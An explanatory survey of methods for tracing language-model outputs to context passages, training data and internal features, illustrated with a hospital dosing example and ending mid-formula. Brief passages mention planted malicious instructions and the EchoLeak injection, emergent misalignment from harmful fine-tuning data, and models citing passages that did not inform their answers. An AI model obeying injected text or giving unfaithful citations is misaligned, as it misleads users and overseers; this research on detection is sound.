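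For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero, so there the planted words do explain the change. The model cited the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. For example, it correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, it gave the same answer but cited the episode. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, did about equally badly. The experiment could have detected a difference of about seven percentage points.

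Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the trap can't establish that. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then written the wrong citation number. It may also have answered from memory even when the citation stays in place. The trap does show that the model sometimes cites a passage because its words match the answer. To find out whether a passage changed the answer, a researcher has to remove the passage.

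### Measuring reliance by removing text

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned removal into a general method that works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. Give the model each reduced context and calculate how probable the original answer now is. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software feeds in the old one, reads off the probability of each token and multiplies them.
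4. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the list of sources that were present.

If *v*ᵢ is 1 when source *i* is present and 0 when it is missing, and *p*(*v*) is the probability of the original answer, the formula is

log[ *p*(*v*) / (1 − *p*(*v*)) ] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The left side is the log-odds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value. Each weight *w*ᵢ is the attribution score of source *i*. The software chooses *b* and the weights to minimise

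Σ (measured log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the subsets. The second term penalises large weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. Statisticians call this method the lasso.

For a small example, suppose the pharmacist asks about a new medicine that was not in the training data, and the assistant answers "40 mg". The context has three sources: the sentence that gives the dose, the hospital's instruction to give a figure, and a sentence about storage. Three sources have only eight subsets, so the software can try them all. (The numbers are illustrative.)

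| Dose sentence | Instruction | Storage sentence | Probability of "40 mg" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.018 | −4.0 |
| no | no | yes | 0.020 | −3.9 |
| no | yes | no | 0.109 | −2.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.119 | −2.0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.731 | 1.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.711 | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.953 | 3.0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.957 | 3.1 |

When all the subsets are available, the best weight for a source without the penalty is the average log-odds with the source minus the average without it. For the dose sentence, this is 2.0 − (−3.0) = 5.0. For the instruction, it is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0, and for the storage sentence, it is 0.05. With λ = 0.4, the penalty moves each weight 0.1 closer to zero and sets any weight smaller than 0.1 in size to zero. The scores are then 4.9, 1.9 and 0. The dose sentence therefore mattered most, the instruction helped less, and the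 storage sentence had almost no effect.

A context of 98 sentences has far too many subsets to try them all, but in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random subsets were enough. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of subsets needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

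Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less probable the answer became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tried, including the leave-one-out test. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. For an attack like EchoLeak, ContextCite could identify the email sentence that caused the leak, but it wouldn't show whether the model had mistaken that sentence for the user's own instruction.

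Replay needed several hundred runs because each run gave only one randomly drawn answer. ContextCite needs far fewer because it measures the answer's probability directly, although testing 32 subsets still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer once. The investigator also needs access to token probabilities. The method scores the exact wording of the answer, so removing the hospital's instruction to be brief makes the bare reply "40 mg" less likely even if the model would give the same dose in a full sentence.

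### Cheaper estimates from attention

As a model writes, each of its hundreds of attention heads gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token feeds into the next one. Averaging these weights to estimate each token's influence takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. In the ContextCite tests, the average worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

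Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that the heads differ too much to average. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football player's field goals, one head concentrated on the distances 27, 21 and 25, which appear in the answer, while others focused on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* its own coefficient θₕ:

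score of a source = Σ θₕ × (attention from head *h* to that source)

The researchers learnt the coefficients by running removal experiments on 2,000 examples with 32 subsets each, or 64,000 runs of the model. They had to do this only once per model, and scoring the sources of a new answer then took less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many removals, including on Phi-3.5-mini, and coefficients learnt from general examples worked about as well as ones learnt for the task. However, AT2 needs access to the model's attention weights, which a hospital that rents a closed model won't normally have.

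*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out tests in a different way. In one version, a smaller model first discards most of the sources, so the large model has fewer to test. Discarding more sources makes the method faster but less faithful.

### Following influence through the model's own sentences

Models often reach an answer in steps. Suppose the context says that a patient weighs 60 kg and that the limit for another medicine is 2 mg per kg. The model writes "60 times 2 is 120", then "The maximum dose is 120 mg". If an investigator attributes only the last sentence and keeps the calculation in place, deleting the patient's weight barely changes how likely the model is to write that sentence, because the calculation already contains the number 120. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this problem among ContextCite's limitations.

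*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a related mistake, the "self-attribution fallacy". The calculation is the main influence on the last sentence, but pointing to it doesn't show which parts of the prompt led to the dose.

CAGE, a method introduced in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025), traces influence back through the intermediate sentences. It starts with any method that scores how much each earlier sentence influenced the next. It sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1, and multiplies these shares along each path back to the prompt. The paper's attribution graphs link pieces of text, whereas the term usually refers to graphs that link features inside a model.

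In the example, suppose the calculation owes 0.5 to the patient's weight and 0.5 to the limit per kilogram. The final sentence owes 0.8 to the calculation and 0.2 directly to the limit. The weight's total share is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the limit's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A method that counted only direct influence would give the weight nothing. If *A* is the table of direct shares, the table of total shares is

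*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix, *A*² holds the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, *A*³ through two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four small Llama and Qwen models with five base methods. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but the base methods had started low. With the base method that replaces one sentence at a time, coverage on Qwen 4B rose from 0.19 to 0.44, so more than half of the relevant sentences still received too much or too little credit. The best coverage in any comparison was 0.64.

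In other tests they deleted the highest-scoring sentences one after another and measured how quickly the original answer became unlikely. CAGE did better in every comparison they report for the mathematics problems, by 16% on average, and in every one for the 8B models on two other datasets, by 11%. They didn't compare it with ContextCite or AT2. CAGE also loses information by setting negative scores to zero. If a sentence in the context warned against exceeding 20 mg and the model still answered 40 mg, the warning had a negative influence, and CAGE would leave it out.

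### Where the methods fail

Duplicate documents are a problem for every removal-based method. Suppose a model that never learnt the old figure gives 40 mg with a probability of 0.05 without the leaflet and 0.90 with it, a rise of 5.1 in log-odds. If the document store holds two identical copies and either is enough, the answer is overdetermined, and the leave-one-out test gives each copy a score of zero. ContextCite does better because some of its random subsets lack both copies. Without the penalty, each copy scores about 2.6, so together they account for the whole rise.

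This advantage disappears with more copies. Five copies would score about 0.3 each, or 1.6 in total. With ten copies, there is a 97% chance that all 32 random subsets contain at least one copy, in which case every copy scores zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the formula to break down when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding back a few subsets to check its predictions, but that wouldn't reveal the problem with ten copies, because each held-back subset would almost certainly contain a copy too. It would be safer to find identical passages first and treat them as one source.

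A source also scores lower when the model has already learnt the same fact in training. In the pharmacist's case the model had learnt the old figure, so the leaflet raised the probability of 40 mg only from 0.90 to 0.95, and its weight would be about 0.7 instead of 5.1. The usual tests of attribution wouldn't count this as a mistake. As *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes them, they check whether the scores match each source's contribution to the original response, and the leaflet's contribution was small. But the model may still have copied the figure from the leaflet, even though it would probably have given the same figure without it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a document, and that researchers have to look inside the model.

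Agents' outputs are harder to trace because agents read their own earlier output. Suppose the dosing agent reads the old leaflet in its third step, writes "limit 40 mg" in its notes, and enters the dose in its twentieth step after rereading the notes. Removing the leaflet from the context of the twentieth step leaves the note in place, so the leaflet appears to have had no effect on the dose. *Tokengeist* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods, which treat the context as flat and attribute one output at a time. The investigator has to trace the dose to the note and then the note to the leaflet, which is possible only if the log includes the context of both steps.

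Finally, removing a sentence can change the meaning of the ones around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. In a leaflet, deleting the heading "Children" could turn a child's dose into an adult's, and the heading's influence would then be measured using a text with a different meaning from the original.

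AT2 blocks the model's attention to the words instead of deleting them. Some of the methods that Walker and Ewetz tested replace a sentence with special tokens or with text from another model. Each replacement can give a different score.

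## Can an output be traced to the training data?

An investigator can delete the old leaflet from the context and question the model again within seconds. To test the effect of the old web pages in the same way, the developer would have to remove them from the training data and retrain the model, which is far too expensive to do for every disputed answer.

Researchers instead use two shortcuts. They search the training data for text that matches the output, or they estimate how the model would have changed if a given piece of text had been missing. The second method is training data attribution in the strict sense, because it estimates which training examples changed an output and by how much.

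### Searching for matching text

The best-known search tool is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues built for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models (*OLMoTrace*, 2025). The institute publishes all the data it trains these models on, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace highlights the parts of a reply that appear word for word in this data and shows the documents that contain them.

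Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every reply would take far too long, so the software prepares an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Suppose the training data were only "the limit is 40 mg daily". The sorted list would be:

- 40 mg daily
- daily
- is 40 mg daily
- limit is 40 mg daily
- mg daily
- the limit is 40 mg daily

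If the model writes "limit is 40 mg once", the software looks up where this phrase would go in the list, which is just after "limit is 40 mg daily". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup finds "limit is 40 mg". Because the list is sorted, the software can halve the search range at each step, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

With the index in place, OLMoTrace goes through five steps:

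1. From each token of the reply, find the longest run of tokens that occurs verbatim in the training data. Discard runs that lie inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the rarest runs. The software multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
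3. Fetch up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well they match the question and the reply, using BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take the most computation, on 98 real conversations. The replies averaged 458 tokens, and the three steps took 4.46 seconds per reply on a machine without graphics processors.

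### Why a match doesn't prove a cause

A matching document contains the same words as the reply, but the model may have learnt those words somewhere else or put them together itself. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solved a competition problem and wrote a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMoTrace found the same line in the training data. A model that had learnt the general method would probably have written that line even if it had never seen it in training. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

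Short matches are especially weak evidence because people often use the same words by coincidence. "40 mg" would match pages about hundreds of other medicines. Even if the assistant had written a full sentence naming the medicine, and three thousand pages contained that sentence, OLMoTrace would show only ten of them, chosen at random.

A search for exact words also misses anything the model has reworded. If the web pages warn readers "never to exceed 40 mg a day" and the model writes "the daily maximum is 40 mg", the longest phrase they share is "40 mg". In computer code, renaming a variable is enough to break up a match. If a model reproduces a forty-line program but changes `dose` to `amount` throughout, the match breaks wherever the new name appears.

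Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, designed a search that tolerates such changes. A small neural network turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that similar pieces get similar lists, and a database returns the 100 nearest candidates. An older plagiarism detector called Winnowing then ranks them. It cuts the code into overlapping strings of five characters, hashes them and compares a selection of the hashes, so renaming a variable changes only the strings that contain it. The test used fragments taken from a store of 100,000 programs, with some names changed, so each fragment had a known source. The combination ranked the right source about as well as Winnowing alone for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. The study left out code that does the same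 job but is written differently, because a model may have generalised such code from many programs, in which case it has no single source.

Ordinary answers can contain little text that matches the training data. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used OLMoTrace on 26,382 English answers by OLMo-2-32B to moral dilemmas and found that only about 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with the retrieved training passages. Most of the overlap was in the model's reasoning rather than its final decision, and right and wrong answers overlapped about equally. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises from varied material instead of copying moral judgements. The low figure is partly due to the tool, which keeps only the rarest matches. It also doesn't rule out that the model relied heavily on a few documents and reworded them.

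### Memorised text

A long verbatim match is much better evidence, because two writers are very unlikely to produce the same fifty words independently, though they may well produce the same eight. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites a test in which Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of texts and checked whether it continued them exactly. It reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.74% of cases when the text was in its training data and in 0.02% when it wasn't. The gap was far smaller for 10 tokens, where the model matched unseen texts about a quarter as often as seen ones. A 50-token match therefore makes it very likely that the model learnt the passage from its training data, which researchers call memorisation.

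Barmina and colleagues measured how often this happens with three models whose training data is public: OLMo 3 32B, Comma, and a Danish model developed from Comma. They generated 10,000 texts for each kind of prompt and searched the training data for each text.

| What the model received | Texts with a copied run of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| an everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| a sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
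| the first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| no prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 had the highest figure, and most of what it copied was programming exercises and other code. The other models often reproduced licences, page templates and old newspaper notices. The copied passages usually occurred many times in the training data, and in those cases a search can identify the passage but not which copy the model learnt it from. This matters little for a software licence, but an author whose article appears on fifty websites may want to know which one the developer took it from.

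Comma also reproduced passages that occurred only once in the training data, with at least one in 6.6% of the texts it wrote without a prompt. Text matching comes closest to identifying a single source document in these cases. All three models were base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the rates for a hospital's chat assistant could be higher or lower.

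### Estimating the effect of one example

Most outputs don't copy long passages from the training data, so researchers need a way to connect an output with training text that shares few of its words. The most studied method is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how an output would change if one example were removed from the training data, without retraining the model.

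Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L(*z*) is a number that is high when the model predicts example *z* badly. Suppose there are *n* examples and we make one of them, *z*, count slightly less, by an amount ε. Training would then minimise

(1/*n*) Σ L(*z*ᵢ) − ε L(*z*)

At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. If ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights, this means

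∇(average loss) − ε ∇L(*z*) = 0

Before the change, the first term was zero by itself. Now the weights have to shift a little, by Δθ, until the first term equals ε ∇L(*z*). How much they must shift depends on how quickly the slopes change, and a table called the Hessian, *H*, holds that information for every pair of weights. A small shift Δθ changes the slopes by *H*Δθ, so *H*Δθ = ε ∇L(*z*), and therefore

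Δθ = ε *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Removing the example completely corresponds to ε = 1/*n*. To see what this does to a disputed answer *z*′, we multiply the shift by the gradient of the loss on that answer. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every example, so researchers usually drop it, which leaves

I(*z*, *z*′) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

A positive score means the answer would have been less likely without the example. If *z*′ is the reply "40 mg", the old web pages should have positive scores and pages with the new dose negative ones.

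The smallest possible model has one weight, which is its guess for a number. Suppose we train it on 2, 4, 6 and 12 with the loss L(*z*) = ½(θ − *z*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 6. For the example 12, the gradient is 6 − 12 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because the slope θ − *z* rises by 1 when θ does. The formula predicts that removing 12 will move the guess by

¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

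In fact the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, so the guess moves by −2. The formula is off because it describes a tiny reduction in one example's weight, but here we removed a quarter of the data. With a thousand examples, the same calculation would be wrong by only 0.1%.

Suppose the disputed answer is 10. Its loss is ½(6 − 10)² = 8, with a gradient of −4, so the estimated effect of removing the example 12 is −4 × −1.5 = 6. The loss actually rises by 10, from 8 to 18. For removing the example 2, the estimated change is −4 and the true change is about −4.4. The estimates are wrong in size, but their signs correctly show that 12 supported the answer and 2 worked against it. People mostly use influence functions for rankings like this.

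### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, and no computer can store it, let alone invert it. But ignoring it distorts the estimate of how far an example shifts the weights, because the same push moves them a long way in a direction where the loss curves gently and hardly at all where it curves sharply. With a slope of 1, the shift is 10 if the curvature is 0.1, but only 0.1 if the curvature is 10.

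*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares three ways to avoid computing the full Hessian. GradSim leaves the Hessian out and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar compresses the gradients into shorter lists and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together. K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this reduces a trillion numbers to two million. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the result but requires another pass through the training data.

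The derivation behind all of these methods also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero and the loss rises in every direction. Real models don't meet this assumption, because developers usually stop training before that point and the loss of a neural network can be flat or even curve downwards in some directions. Standard fixes make the formula computable again, but as Sindlinger and colleagues note, they also move its result away from the effect of actually removing an example.

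### Following the training run

Trajectory methods avoid this assumption by following the path that training took, instead of looking only at the finished model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examine a version that asks what would have happened if one example had been missing from one particular training step *t**. Its formula is

η ∇L(θ_T, *z*′)ᵀ [ (*I* − η*H*_T₋₁) … (*I* − η*H*_t*₊₁) ] ∇L(θ_t*, *z*)

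The formula reads from right to left. The gradient at step *t** times the learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps and is held constant here for simplicity, is the change the example made to the weights. Each bracket describes how one later training step alters that change, and the gradient at the left converts what remains at the final step *T* into an effect on the answer. In a model with one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9, so about 35% of it is left after ten steps. An example can therefore have a larger effect simply because it came later in training.

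Deng and colleagues found that earlier methods wrongly assumed that training used plain gradient steps. Most developers now use an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales every step and carries over momentum from previous ones. To measure the resulting error, Deng and colleagues retrained models with single examples left out of a step and compared the real effects with the estimates. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. At the lowest learning rates, correcting the formula for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. At the highest rate they tried on Llama, even the corrected method reached only 0.28, because small errors at each step grow and add up.

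These methods need a record of the training run, including the examples and learning rate used at each step. A developer that has kept only the finished weights can't use these methods. Other methods that follow training, such as MAGIC (2025) and SOURCE (2024), could more closely match the effect of actually removing examples from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their comparison because they don't scale well to large numbers of questions.

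### Checking the estimates with filtered training data

Deng and colleagues tested whether an estimate predicts the effect of removing one example. For someone investigating a wrong answer, the more practical question is whether the top-ranked examples have anything to do with the error, which Sindlinger and colleagues tested in three stages.

The researchers first chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence with that property from the training data. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have made the difference on these questions. The researchers then used each method to rank a sample of about five million training sentences by how much more each one supported the right version of a test sentence than a wrong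 version, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. In the pharmacist's case, the same procedure would compare the scores for "40 mg" and "20 mg".

| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | about equal |
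| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in a mixed collection of public texts | 35% | lower |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

The methods clearly do better than chance, since the property is rare in the data as a whole. But for facts, like the one in the pharmacist's question, about two thirds of even the best method's top ten sentences didn't contain both parts of the fact. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was slightly ahead on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout.

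The other sentences are not necessarily all errors. The model may have learnt to write "the boy hurt himself" partly from sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", and Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the sentences without the grammatical property were related to it in this way. The results for facts are harder to judge. Each fact linked two names, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the names, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only Paris could be real causes, because a model that has read the name very often is more likely to give it as an answer. But 22% were sentences without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored well because the method adjusts for gradient size and so favours very short texts.

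The filtered model also shows how hard it is to say where a fact comes from. The full Wikipedia model was right about roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough text to learn from. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find with both names, and many with only one, but the retrained model still got about 400 of those 660 right. The removed sentences were therefore not necessary for those 400 facts. Some mentions probably slipped through the filter, and a model can also guess well from related facts.

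These models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens and only once for each amount of data. The little evidence from larger models is no more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

### When many documents teach the same thing

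The old dose appeared on thousands of pages, and such repetition makes attribution harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. No other text contained these facts, so the researchers knew exactly which documents the model had learned them from. They varied the number of documents per fact and measured recall, the share of the right documents that an attribution method put at the top of its list.

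A method called TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 with one document per fact, but below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. Part of the decline may be faithful to the leave-one-out idea, because removing one of 50 documents changes very little. But ranking documents about other functions above the right ones is still an error. BM25 found the right documents with little trouble, because the invented names made them easy to identify by word matching.

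Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and after training the model predicts exactly those tokens with confidence. The usual loss for a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, and its gradient shrinks as *p* approaches 1. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The derivatives of the two with respect to *p* are −1/*p* and −1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], so

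gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model gives the token that states the fact a probability of 0.99, the usual loss shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of its full size, while tokens the model predicts poorly keep most of theirs. The standard methods then average over the whole document, which further reduces the important token's effect on the score. In one case, changing the loss moved the right document from rank 582 out of 1,000 to rank 1. Changing the loss and also counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for several methods. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where the researchers checked the rankings by retraining. Some of the poor results with facts may therefore come from how people have applied influence functions, and could improve.

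### Different methods blame different documents

If two methods ranked the same documents at the top, investigators could trust the result more, even without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models made by fine-tuning seven base models on five datasets. The methods belong to four families, which compare texts by gradients, the model's internal states, the output of a separate text-comparison model, or shared words.

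Rankings from different families had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test, in which the scores from one method had to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it passed 65% only when shared words were paired with text-comparison models. Even these figures can overstate agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each test case and that weight can be negative. A method that ranked the documents in exactly the opposite order would therefore pass.

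The study didn't include retraining any models without the top documents, so it can't show which family is right. It does show that the choice of method can determine who is blamed. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim.

### What exact retraining couldn't settle

The leave-one-out test would have problems even if a developer had unlimited computers and could retrain the model without any page it chose. The first problem is randomness. Two training runs on the same data give slightly different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of "40 mg" varies from run to run by about 0.02, and one web page changes it by 0.00001. To detect an effect that small, the developer would need about eight million runs with the page and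 eight million without it. Keeping the starting weights and the order fixed removes most of this noise, but then the result applies to that particular run and could be different in another.

An example's influence can also depend on which other examples are present. In the toy model trained on 2, 4, 6 and 12, removing 6 alone changes nothing, because the mean of 2, 4 and 12 is also 6. Removing 12 alone lowers the mean to 4. Removing both lowers it to 3, rather than the 4 that adding the separate effects would give, because removing 6 does change the mean once 12 is gone. Sindlinger and colleagues saw something similar with facts. Their filtered model correctly answered a few questions that the full model got wrong, apparently because removing sentences about Warsaw had eliminated a tempting wrong answer to a question about the capital of another country.

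Three thousand old pages overdetermine the output, so it makes more sense to remove them all at once, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with their grammatical patterns. Another approach, datamodelling, trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a formula that predicts the output from which parts were included. ContextCite uses the same idea, but datamodelling requires training a new model for each subset.

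### Tracing behaviour to fine-tuning data

Attribution is easier when the data is small and recent. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a few thousand selected examples. At that scale, an investigator can score every example, remove the highest-scoring ones and repeat the fine-tuning to see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. When they removed the most influential examples and fine-tuned again, the rating fell substantially in every case.

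Their own method changes what the influence function measures. An ordinary influence function starts from one answer, so it tends to find examples with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues start from a concept. Inside a model, each piece of text produces a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction **v** in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. If *f*_v measures how strongly the model's internal state points in that direction, the influence of an example is

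I_v(*z*) = ∇*f*_v(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

where *x* is a test prompt. The only change is at the left of the formula, where the gradient of the concept takes the place of the gradient of a particular answer. This gave the best results on all four sets of data.

The method took about as long as an ordinary influence function, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A simplified version skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds and did comparably well in many cases. But because it measures what an example contains rather than what the model learnt from it, it can give a high score to text the model would have written anyway.

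Concept influence explains general tendencies rather than individual replies. If the hospital had fine-tuned its assistant on old conversations and it had become overconfident about doses, the method might well identify which conversations were responsible. It probably wouldn't help explain why the assistant wrote 40 instead of 20, because nobody is likely to have a direction for that one number.

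### Who can run these methods

Nearly every method in this section requires the training data, and most also require the model's weights. Barmina and colleagues had to rule out most models with downloadable weights because their developers haven't released the complete training data. Even for open models, tracing can take considerable computing and storage. Indexing the training data for OLMo 3 took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and produced a 52-terabyte index.

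The developer of a closed model could build such an index and search it for the name of the medicine next to "40 mg". The search would quickly show whether the old pages were in the training data and how many, but not how much they contributed to the answer. The hospital can search only the public web. If it finds the old dose on three thousand pages, it has shown that the model could have learnt the figure from them, but it can't confirm that the developer used any of them.

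## Can an output be traced through the model's internal computation?

Removal tests can't always show whether the assistant copied 40 mg from the old leaflet or produced the figure it learnt in training. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to work out what the numbers inside the model mean.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to trace outputs through a model's internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Its best-known method for tracing a single output is circuit tracing, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, set out in two papers in March 2025.

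### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token of the text and updates the list layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately and consists of thousands of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and produces a number that stays near zero unless the sum is large enough.

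Most neurons in current language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes tracing much harder than if each neuron stood for one thing. One likely reason is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many of them. Earlier work gave some reason to hope for a simpler picture. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected older networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and negation.

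Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts (the numbers are invented):

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 1 |
| dosage | 1 | 3 |
| rhyme | 2 | 2 |

Both neurons are active for all three concepts, so neither is enough to identify a concept by itself. Even together they can be ambiguous, because a reading of (2, 2) could be rhyme at full strength, or Texas and dosage at half strength each. If a text usually involves only a few concepts at a time, rhyme is the better guess because it requires only one. This preference for explanations with few active concepts is called sparsity.

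### Replacing a layer with sparse features

A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to produce nearly the same output as an MLP from the same input. It has far more units than the MLP, but training penalises it for using many of them at once. These units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Its two steps are

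*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ *x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₘ = *D*₁ₘ *a*₁ + *D*₂ₘ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₘₘ *a*ₘ

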